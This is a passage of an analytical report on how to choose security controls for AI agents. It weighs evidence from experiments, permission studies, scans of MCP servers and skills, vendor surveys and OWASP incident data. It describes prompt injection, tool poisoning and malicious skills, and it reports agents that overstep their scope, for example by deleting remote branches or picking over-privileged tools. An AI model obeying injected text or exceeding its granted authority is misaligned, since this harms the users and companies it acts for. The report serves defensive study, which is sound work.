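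Researchers also usually write the policies for their own experiments. Bühler and colleagues wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, when they could already see what each server did. An engineer at the shop would have to write her manifests before the attack. Defences that do well against fixed attacks also generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

These experiments test hostile text, hostile software or forbidden requests, so none gives a usable estimate for the agent's own errors. No experiment yet supports the shop example's assumption that narrower permissions cut losses from those errors by two thirds.

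### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would test all three families of controls on the same agent and tasks. It could use the shop's agent, with a realistic set of tickets, a payment service and several servers and skills. Some tickets would contain injections, some connections would be hostile, and some tasks would be ambiguous enough to cause mistakes without an attacker.

It is difficult to compare the families at equal effort. One way is to give three engineers 80 hours each, one for permissions, one for runtime controls and one for vetting. Four more teams would each split 80 hours between two or all three families. Comparing these seven set-ups would show the best use of two weeks of engineering. To measure overlap, the researchers would also combine the first three engineers' work, in full, in every possible combination. Including an agent with no added controls, the experiment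 would need twelve set-ups and 560 hours of engineering, or 14 working weeks.

The engineers shouldn't see the attacks before they finish, but the attackers should see the controls. A second round should assume that the model is already compromised, as *Bounded Agents* does in one of its tests. This round would test permissions and runtime controls even if the model resists nearly every injection, so the results would still be useful when the shop changes models.

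The researchers should report the money lost on each of the three paths, the tickets resolved correctly, the delay, and the staff time spent on approvals and false alarms. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 435 attack cases per set-up to reliably distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one, and AgentTrap has 91. They should also run each case several times, because one of Gore's agents avoided an injection by an unusual line of reasoning that it never repeated in similar tests.

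## Measurements of deployed permissions, servers and skills

Several groups have studied working systems to measure how much authority companies give agents, how many of the available servers and skills are hostile, and how carefully people read approval prompts. Experiments can't show these things because they test agents set up for the purpose. Most of the groups' counts measure exposure, meaning what could go wrong, so a team has to do more work before it can use them in the loss formula.

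### How much of their access people use

The largest count of permissions comes from Oso, which makes software for managing permissions, including those of agents, and Cyera, which sells data security. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days. Workers used 4% of the permissions they held.

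Much of the 96% may come from people who don't use the application at all. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, while the other 96 had active credentials but never opened the system, according to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026). The active workers left 83% of their permissions unused. An agent usually works for somebody who does use the application, so 83% is a better guide than 96% to the unused access it would inherit. Closing dormant accounts is worthwhile but wouldn't narrow that agent's access.

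The figures are hard to reconcile, because if 4% of workers each used 17% of their permissions and everyone held the same number, total use would be below 1%. Either active workers hold more permissions than others, or a few busy applications raise the average.

Oso's counting method also misses some excess access. It defines a permission as an action on a type of record, such as viewing sales opportunities, so a worker who views one opportunity out of 500 counts as having used 100% of that permission. By the same rule, the shop's payment key would have fully used its refund permission after one refund, although it could refund every payment in the account. In a separate measurement of individual records, workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

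Access that goes unused during a 90-day window may still be needed for yearly tasks, such as closing the accounts. Companies therefore can't always revoke it "without anyone noticing", as Cyera claims they can.

Which permissions people hold matters more for estimating losses than how many they hold. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* reports that 31% of workers can modify or delete sensitive data and 13% can export it. Cyera gives the 31% figure for regulated data, such as health and financial records, but also says that only 13% of workers can reach regulated data, so Oso's wording is presumably correct. In most companies' Salesforce systems, about 5% of users had administrator rights, but in some, nearly 30% did.

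Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, argues that excess access used to be tolerable because people work slowly and use judgement, whereas agents work fast and lack judgement. He was not a disinterested party, having promised to shave his head if the study found that workers used most of their access. The companies sampled also already pay for access-management tools, so others may be in a worse state.

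The study mostly measured people. Oso's definition of a user allows for services and AI agents, but the results don't separate them from people, so they can't show how much inherited access an agent would use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of agents themselves. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a more limited one would have worked. These were test scenarios, but the results support Neray's worry that agents will use authority that people leave unused.

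The same paper cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts for building and testing software, had more privilege than they needed. Excess privilege is therefore a problem for automated scripts as well as people's accounts. Because nearly every workflow had it, the finding doesn't help in deciding what to fix first.

Narrowing permissions would not necessarily cut the shop's losses by 96% or 83%. Suppose the payment key allows 50 kinds of action and refunds need three. Removing the other 47 would eliminate 94% of the permissions, but losses would hardly change if most attackers want fraudulent refunds. The invented example assumed a cut of two thirds, and the Oso and Cyera data neither support nor contradict that assumption.

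### What MCP servers can do, and how many have flaws

Noma Security, the vendor whose whitepaper was discussed earlier, checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight categories of risky capability. Help Net Security reports that one in four servers exposes an agent to code execution. The most common risk across servers and skills is the ability to change data or system state. A typical large company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

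These figures count what software can do. The shop's payment server would fall into the most common category, servers that can make changes, because the shop connected it to issue refunds. Noma's figure for combinations is more useful because a team can use it to decide which servers to restrict or split up. Half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted content and reach sensitive data, which puts all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" in a single connection.

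*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. A vulnerability is a defect, such as a server passing a stranger's text straight to the computer's command line. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model.

Searching for "MCP" in CVEs, the public records of known flaws, can overstate the problem because the abbreviation has other meanings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and kept 24 that concerned the protocol, most of them Critical or High severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 and kept 35 about open-source servers. The raw counts were about three to five times the filtered counts.

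With reports from GitHub added, the second paper's collection came to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. This isn't a rate, because the researchers included those servers for having known vulnerabilities. To get a rate, somebody has to decide how many servers there are, and the answers vary enormously:

- *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 listings in nine registries. When its researchers tried to start 7,222 of the servers on their own machines, 86.3% of those written in Python worked, but only 11.9% of those written in Rust.
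- *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for servers running on the open internet in July and confirmed about 640, of which it fully tested 414. An outside estimate from May put the number of MCP-related addresses above 21,000. Of 464 servers that one of its scans confirmed, 193 were missing three days later.

Percentages from such scans describe public servers that were running or that started easily. They are weak evidence about a server that a payment company maintains, and they don't include companies' private servers.

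Some risks come from the registry rather than the server's code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that some maintainers had pasted their own GitHub tokens into public listings. An attacker who copied such a token could add malicious instructions to a harmless server.

### Why skill scans range from 42% to 0.06%

Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. They counted deliberate malware, careless code and merely risky habits, such as not fixing the version of a dependency. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because a tool that tests for password theft looks much like one that steals passwords. Only 5.2% of all skills had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice.

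*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving the same lead researcher, examined 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file use. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that showed signs of trouble and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed all 157.

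The researchers call the 157 a lower bound. They re-examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. This suggests about 80 more in the whole group, which would raise the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't gone off within the 60 seconds allowed. If all such skills were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That is surely too high, since plenty of ordinary code waits for a condition before acting, but 60 seconds is a short time to watch for a delayed attack.

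Two other large scans found similarly low shares of malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered 134,934 skills and found 82 that hid a malicious payload behind a useful function.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the largest scan, had Austrian public funding. It collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners that marketplaces use. On ClawHub, which mainly serves users of the agent OpenClaw, the marketplace's own scanner flagged 41.9% of skills. On Skills.sh, three scanners flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh; 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

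Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners make mistakes because they examine each skill by itself. For example, a skill that deletes remote files can look malicious on its own but make sense as part of a project for managing servers. They sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare 2,887 of them with the surrounding project. Only 15 still looked suspicious.

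That is 0.52% of the flagged skills that were checked, not of all skills. The model saw only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers inspected 18 projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 15%.

| Scan | Skills | What it counted | Share |
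|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub's own scanner | 14,244 | Flagged | 41.9% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any vulnerability, broadly defined | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Strong signs of malice | 5.2% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Malicious, after manual review | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, after running and manual review | 0.16% |
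| Holzbauer and colleagues, five scanners | 27,111 | Flagged by all five | 0.12% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Malicious and disguised | 0.06% |

Averages across whole collections hide a much higher rate of malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues left it out of their project comparison because its skills have no GitHub project to compare with. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's report that a single campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues give a total of 18,412 for early March. Even of that larger total, 800 would be 4.3%, about 27 times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious elsewhere.

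The attacks are also repetitive. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent has to install before the skill will work. In the collection of Liu, Chen and colleagues, one attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. A company could defeat the fake prerequisite without scanning skills, by using a permission or runtime control to stop its agents from installing software.

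### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

An approval step like the one in Portia's refund agent only helps if the person reads the request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

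Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Judging reviewers requires knowing how often they approve a request they should have refused.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model checks each action instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

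Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. Someone whose own database was at stake would probably look more carefully. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both controls would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. People would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their catches had been independent of auto mode's, so the two controls tend to catch the same commands.

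A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that lists human approval among its controls should check how many of its agents still require it.

People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Approving a few large refunds a day may be more like reviewing a plan than clicking through dozens of shell commands. If so, the shop should keep the approval threshold high enough that requests stay rare.

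Anthropic's earlier post also has data on the agent's own errors, which the attack experiments couldn't measure. The company's engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The classifier missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Stopping 83% of errors would be much better than the 50% in the shop's example. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. A coding agent's mistakes may also be easier to recognise than an undeserved refund.

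A sandbox also spares people constant prompts, because an agent can work inside it without asking about each command. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox therefore saves more prompts when more of the work stays inside it. A coding agent can edit and test inside one for hours, but every refund requires access outside it, so a sandbox wouldn't reduce the number of prompts the shop's approver handles.

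### Injected instructions on the public web

The loss formula starts with the number of attempts. For prompt injection, the best public count comes from web pages. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". It used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and people then reviewed the results. Most of the raw matches were articles explaining prompt injection.

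Many of the real ones were pranks, attempts to make an assistant recommend a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files. Google judged these crude and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The 32% rise has no published starting figure, so it could mean 13 pages instead of 10, or 13,000 instead of 10,000. The scan also doesn't measure how many agents read those pages or obeyed them. It leaves out most social media, and the shop's agent reads tickets rather than the web. The shop could get a better estimate by searching its own old tickets for the same phrases, which would take an afternoon and replace the invented figure of 20 attempts a year with an actual count.

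### From a flag to an expected loss

A scanner flags text or code that matches a pattern. The match counts as a vulnerability once somebody confirms that the flaw exists, and the flaw endangers a particular company if an attacker can reach it there. An incident requires somebody to exploit the flaw or the agent to trigger it by accident, and the loss depends on what the agent could do.

This example shows how much the choice of starting figure matters. Suppose the shop has 20 tool connections, picked more or less at random, and a quarter of them can run code, as in Noma's count of servers, so five are exposed in this way. The malicious share could be 0.2%, which is typical of the large skill scans, or 4%, roughly ClawHub's share during the campaign. In the shop's earlier example, a hostile connection caused an average loss of $270,000, after allowing for the chance that existing limits stopped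 it.

| | 0.2% malicious | 4% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that can run code | 5 | 5 |
| Expected number of malicious connections | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 4% | 56% |
| Expected loss | $10,800 | $216,000 |
| Saved by vetting that stops 80% | $8,640 | $172,800 |

A team that treated all five exposed connections as hostile would estimate its expected loss at $1.35 million, 125 times too high for the case in the left-hand column. It would then spend its two weeks looking for malware that most likely isn't there.

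The five connections still deserve attention, even if their developers are entirely honest, because an injected instruction or the agent's own mistake could do the most damage through them. The remedy is to remove code execution where nobody needs it and isolate it where somebody does. A high share of powerful connections is therefore an argument for permissions and runtime controls.

How much to spend on vetting depends on the share of connections that are malicious. If the share is 0.2%, vetting that costs $15,000 doesn't pay for itself just by catching malicious connections. To break even, it would also have to prevent about 7% of injection attempts. If the share is 4%, it pays for itself more than eleven times over. These rates come from skills, and servers may differ. Malicious skills also cluster by campaign, so 20 skills from one bad publisher are not 20 independent samples.

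Still, the columns differ by $205,200, and the shop can remove most of that difference by choosing where its connections come from. The engineer could spend an hour writing a rule that staff may install connections only from publishers the shop already knows, then decide how to spend the rest of the fortnight.

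## Surveys of organisations that run agents

Counts of unused permissions and malicious skills measure exposure, but a survey can record both which controls an organisation has and whether it has had incidents. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) is the source of the best-known figure in favour of putting permissions first. It reports incidents at 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems, about 4.5 times the 17% at organisations with least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs.

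Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of Teleport, which sells access control for infrastructure, treats the gap as cause and effect. In SC Media's *The real crisis*, he tells organisations to start with least privilege, calling it the "highest-ROI security intervention available right now".

### Where the 4.5 comes from

A research firm interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone for Teleport in December 2025. Of these, 35% reported a confirmed AI-related incident, and another 24% suspected one but could not prove it.

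Teleport doesn't publish the sizes of the two groups, so an exact confidence interval can't be calculated, but the sizes can be roughly estimated from its other percentages. If "incident" includes suspected incidents, the overall rate is 59%, and rates of 76% and 17% average out to 59% only if the groups contain about 146 and 59 organisations. The over-privileged group would then be 71% of the sample, close to the 70% who told Teleport that their AI systems had more access than a human would get for the same work. With those sizes, 111 of 146 organisations had incidents in one group and 10 of 59 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates then runs from about 2.5 to 8, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

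Teleport's groups also may not match their descriptions. It describes them as having more access than needed or access appropriate to the task, but the only access question it reports compares an agent's access with a human's. An agent with the same access as a human support worker would pass that comparison even if it needed only a tenth of that access to issue refunds.

The ratio also compares shares of organisations that had incidents, although Teleport (2026) announced it as "4.5x more security incidents". An organisation with one incident counts the same as one with fifty.

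Replacing the invented assumption in the shop's loss formula, that narrower permissions cut losses by two thirds, with the ratio of 4.5 would not settle the shop's $65,000 choice, which changes at a cut of 63%. A ratio of 4.5 would mean a cut of 78%, but the interval would allow any cut from 60% to 87%, even if the whole gap were cause and effect and losses fell in proportion to the share of organisations affected.

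### Other explanations for the gap

Teleport also found incidents at 72% of the organisations that were confident in their AI deployment and at 33% of the others. Organisations that use a lot of AI may be both more confident and more exposed, which is a more likely explanation than confidence itself causing incidents. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar pattern in a survey by FusionAuth, which sells identity software.

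Heavy use of AI could also explain the privilege gap. Kontsevoy writes that broad access is easier to grant when a company is trying to ship fast, and such a company probably also deploys more agents. If every agent had a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its access, a company with four agents would have a 19% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 28 agents would have a 76% chance. That is close to Teleport's result, even though permissions make no difference in this example. Teleport gives a similar explanation for the high incident rates in financial services (84%) and software (79%), which it attributes to those industries being further along in adopting AI.

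Hindsight could also produce the gap. After an agent deletes something important, the security team investigates and usually finds that the agent could have done its job with less access. A team that has had no incident may never check whether its agents have more access than they need. In the reconstructed figures, 92% of organisations with an incident called their access excessive, against 42% of those without. If incidents make people that much more critical of the access they granted, the gap would appear even if every organisation had granted the same amount.

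Some organisations also monitor their systems more closely than others. They will find more incidents and more excess access, which widens the gap. But if the teams that enforce least privilege also monitor best, they will record incidents that others miss, and the gap will understate the benefit of least privilege. Teleport's figures can't show which effect is larger.

Many of the systems in Teleport's survey weren't agents. Its definition of AI in infrastructure includes chat interfaces for searching company knowledge, compliance automation and incident detection. Only 79% of respondents were evaluating or deploying agents, so the answers from at least a fifth of the sample concern something other than agents.

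Teleport compared incident rates by industry, maturity, confidence, use of long-lived passwords and keys, and privilege, and reported privilege in its headline as the most predictive factor. When a survey compares several factors, the largest gap tends to shrink if the survey is repeated. Because Teleport has a commercial interest in the result, it would be better for someone who doesn't sell access control to repeat this one.

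Least privilege may still prevent incidents, since an agent can't delete a database that its credentials don't let it touch. But the 4.5 figure is compatible with a large benefit, a small one or none.

### Why self-rated access is a poor measure

A second survey shows that people can misjudge how much access their own agents have. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Cequence Security, which sells a gateway that checks agents' actions as they happen, paid for the survey and published it in August 2026. *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% were confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 33% granted least-privilege access.

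SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that about 38% of organisations gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, and 8% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process. Since only 6% of respondents lacked confidence, about six in ten must have been confident about access that they hadn't limited to the task.

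Some of this mismatch may have a reasonable explanation. Nearly half of the 94% were only "somewhat confident". According to TechInformed, the least-privilege question was about new agents, while the confidence question covered agents in general, so a company could have reduced its older agents' permissions after a review. That is unlikely to account for six in ten organisations, particularly when some of them never review access.

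Survey answers about agents' access seem to depend at least as much on the wording of the question as on the access itself. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), which reports on 228 responses to a survey that the identity vendor Aembit paid for, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need. In Teleport's survey, 70% said their AI systems had more access than a human would. In EMA's survey, at most 6% doubted that their own agents had only the access they needed. People may find it easier to admit that agents in general have too much access than that their own do.

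This is a serious problem for Teleport's comparison, which depends on respondents putting themselves in the right group. If they made random mistakes, the true gap would be wider than 76% to 17%, because each group would contain organisations that belong in the other. But if having an incident changes how respondents answer, the mistakes aren't random and can create a gap where none exists. A better survey would ask for something respondents can look up, such as the list of actions the agent's credential allows, and compare it with the logs, as Oso did for people's accounts.

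The press article *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) adds another error by reporting a share of organisations as a share of agents. Each company gives one answer, whether it has three carefully limited agents or 300 uncontrolled ones, so the true share of agents could be far from 33%.

### What "only 8% never" means

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, collected 445 responses in late 2025 for a survey paid for by Zenity, which sells agent security products. The alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

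Just over half of respondents (53%) chose "occasionally" or "sometimes", so the answers don't support the conclusion by Zenity's chief executive that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". However, the 8% figure for "never" may be too high. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some who answered "never" may not have noticed violations.

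The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one to ask for a quote. The agent could send that email, so its technical permissions were broader than its owner intended. The finding is therefore some evidence that overly broad permissions are common. It doesn't show that narrowing them should come first, because requiring approval for each outgoing email would also have stopped the agent.

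The share of organisations reporting trouble varies widely between surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. In EMA's, 65% reported an agent acting outside its intended scope, but only 29% reported measurable harm. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* reports agent-related breaches at one in five organisations, while Alger quotes the software company AvePoint's figure of 88% for AI-related breaches. "Incident", "breach" and "out of scope" cover very different events, so the shop can't use any of these percentages as its yearly number of errors or attacks.

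### Runtime controls and tool connections

There is less survey evidence on runtime protection and tool connections. Several surveys measured how many organisations have these controls, but unlike Teleport's figures of 76% and 17% for permissions, their published findings do not compare incidents with and without the controls.

| Family | Practice | Share of organisations | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
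| Permissions | Least-privilege access for agents | 33% | EMA, for Cequence Security |
| Runtime controls | Human approval or review of sensitive actions | 53% | Baron |
| Runtime controls | Authorisation checked when the agent attempts an action | 34% | EMA, for Cequence Security |
| Runtime controls | Runtime checks on sensitive actions | 32% | Baron |
| Runtime controls | Automated prevention | 3% | Teleport |
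| Connection vetting | MCP connections limited to an approved list | 56% | EMA, for Cequence Security |
| Connection vetting | Supply chain validation | 16% | NeuralTrust |

The figures for runtime protection range from 3% to 53%, partly because the surveys asked different questions. Teleport asked about governance of AI systems in general, while Baron asked about safeguards for sensitive actions and let respondents choose several. The 53% figure is for human approval, and it overstates protection if people approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did. The Paypers describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 11% of respondents automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry.

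The 56% for approved lists also looks better than it is, because fewer than half of those organisations, about 28% of the whole sample, have a dedicated team that regularly maintains the list. Another 14% let agents connect to anything through MCP. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 technical leaders about MCP itself, but its main findings are about adoption. It reports that 64% of software companies see security as an obstacle, but this measures how many are worried about security, not how many have been harmed.

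EMA could produce the missing comparison for runtime controls from answers it already has. It asked each organisation whether it checks authorisation at the moment an agent acts, and whether an agent had ever acted out of scope. Comparing the roughly 69 organisations that check with the 133 that don't would have most of the weaknesses of Teleport's comparison, but the evidence for permissions and runtime controls would at least be equally weak. For now, only permissions have a dramatic figure, largely because of which questions the sponsors chose to publicise.

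The sponsors' advice closely matches their products. Teleport recommends limiting access first. Dasher (2026), in *Agents Without Guardrails*, starts from EMA's findings that many organisations can't reliably list their agents and that most have had an agent act outside its scope. He concludes that governance has to move to runtime, where Cequence's gateway works. His argument has some merit for a refund agent, because the authority to pay refunds doesn't settle whether paying hundreds of them is part of the job. But that reasoning rests on how the controls work, and the survey figures add little to it.

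### A design that could show cause

Surveys are good at showing what security leaders believe. They can also show roughly how common a practice is if the question names something concrete, such as a list of approved servers. To show that a control prevents losses, researchers need a record of the control made before the loss and a record of the loss that doesn't depend on memory.

Insurers are well placed to collect both. An insurer could record each customer's controls when the policy starts, check them against the actual credentials and server lists, and match them to claims over the following year. Because the record would predate the claims, hindsight couldn't change it. The insurer would also need to record how many agents each customer runs and what they can do, so that it could compare a company with 28 agents to others of similar size. Claims would provide losses in dollars, which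 are required for the shop's formula and missing from all of these surveys.

If 4% of customers made a claim each year and a control halved that, the insurer would need about 1,140 customers with the control and 1,140 without it to detect the difference reliably. The claims data would also leave out losses below the policy's excess. Companies that narrow permissions may be more careful in other ways too, and matching companies by size would not fully remove that difference.

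Choosing at random which agents get a control first would remove this bias. A company with 200 agents can't narrow all their permissions in the same week, so it could randomise the order and compare the agents already restricted with those still waiting. One company would probably see too few serious losses to learn much from them, but it could use the same logs for both groups to count harmful or unauthorised actions that took effect. Several companies could pool their data on losses. Companies could use the same method to test a new runtime check or a review of tool connections.

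## Incident records and what they say about priorities

Incident records could show where agents do harm more reliably than surveys, because they start from specific events rather than from what people remember and how they describe their own controls. OWASP used incident records for the first time in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 4 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list ranks risks in applications built on large language models and is separate from OWASP's agentic Top 10.

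### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as they had for earlier editions. OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Project co-founder Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that automatic classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

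The project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The incident data carried a quarter of the weight, which could still move an entry if its rankings in the vote and the data were far apart. Misinformation, which covers wrong or unsupported output that a person or program acts on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

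Voters put prompt injection first and it stayed first, although OWASP says it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Excessive agency, OWASP's name for the risk from giving a model too much functionality, permission or autonomy, rose from sixth to third, and for this risk the vote was consistent with the incidents.

A weighted average of ranks is hard to reconcile with this result. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and 11th at best in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports full agreement between the vote and the incidents on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If that risk ranked second in both, its average would be 2, putting it ahead of prompt injection. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks. For example, using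 voting scores would put prompt injection first if it won the vote by a wide margin.

The word "incident" also needs care, since vulnerability databases include flaws that nobody has exploited. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real breaches, disclosed flaws, researchers' attacks, findings by hired testers, and an entry for each attack test in two scanning tools. It had 7,725 entries at one release. OWASP's collection is close to that size, but this doesn't show that the two are the same. Each entry in the dataset is labelled as curated, reviewed or automatic, so users can at least filter by quality.

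Counting incidents also leaves out the size of each loss. A chatbot's wrong answer and a theft from hundreds of companies each count as one incident.

### Does good defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defence effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the records understate the risk because teams have already spent money and effort defending against it.

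This could be true, but the same low count has at least three other possible explanations. Each one predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Companies block many serious attempts, and poorly defended agents suffer more successful ones | Compare attempts and successes across agents with different defences |
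| Victims don't report them | Private files contain many successful injections that never became public | Compare insurers' or investigators' files with public records |
| Classifiers file them elsewhere | Many incidents filed as data leaks began with an injection | Have people re-read a random sample of records |
| Attackers rarely try | Even undefended agents receive few serious attempts | Run decoy agents with fake data and no defences |

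Google's scan of the public web found few malicious injections, which gives some support to the last explanation. But the scan didn't cover emails or support tickets, which a serious attacker might prefer to use.

Tests of models make it less likely that the defence effect fully explains why incidents have been rare. Even with safeguards, persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. If many determined attackers had been targeting agents like that, such safeguards wouldn't have kept incidents rare. Wilson himself says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is consistent with the defence effect only if controls outside the model stop the attacks that models miss.

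Underreporting is also likely. MIT, which uses a language model to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias. Prompt injections are especially easy to miss because the agent makes a valid call with a valid credential. A company may discover that records have leaked without learning that a sentence in a support ticket caused the leak.

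Incidents can be misclassified. A round-up by OWASP (2025) describes an exploit in which hidden instructions in tool descriptions made applications using GPT-4.1 leak data. It labels the exploit "LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection", but LLM02 in that year's list was sensitive information disclosure. The exploit involved both, so a classifier that had to choose one could reasonably choose either. If it usually chose the outcome (disclosure) over the cause (injection), prompt injection would rank lower even if the attacks had not changed.

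Comparing models would be a better test of whether defences explain the low incident count. In the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded far more often against some current models than others. If defences are the reason for the low count, agents built on the weaker models should have incidents more often. Researchers could check this if a register recorded the model behind each incident and they knew roughly how many agents used each model.

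If the defence effect is real, a company should keep its existing defences, because removing them would let the attacks succeed again. But if those defences already stop most injections, adding another may stop few more, so additional spending may do more good elsewhere.

OWASP would also need to apply the argument evenly. Companies work hard to prevent stolen passwords and tampered software, so incident counts for those risks should understate the danger too. Without figures for blocked attempts, OWASP has no good way to decide how much to raise one risk relative to another.

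### What the rise of excessive agency supports

Excessive agency's third-place ranking looks like a strong argument for narrowing permissions first. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security vendor Zenity, says in an OWASP press release (2026) that the ranking "tells enterprises where to start", which is by containing what a fooled agent can reach. Dave Hayes of the identity vendor FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach.

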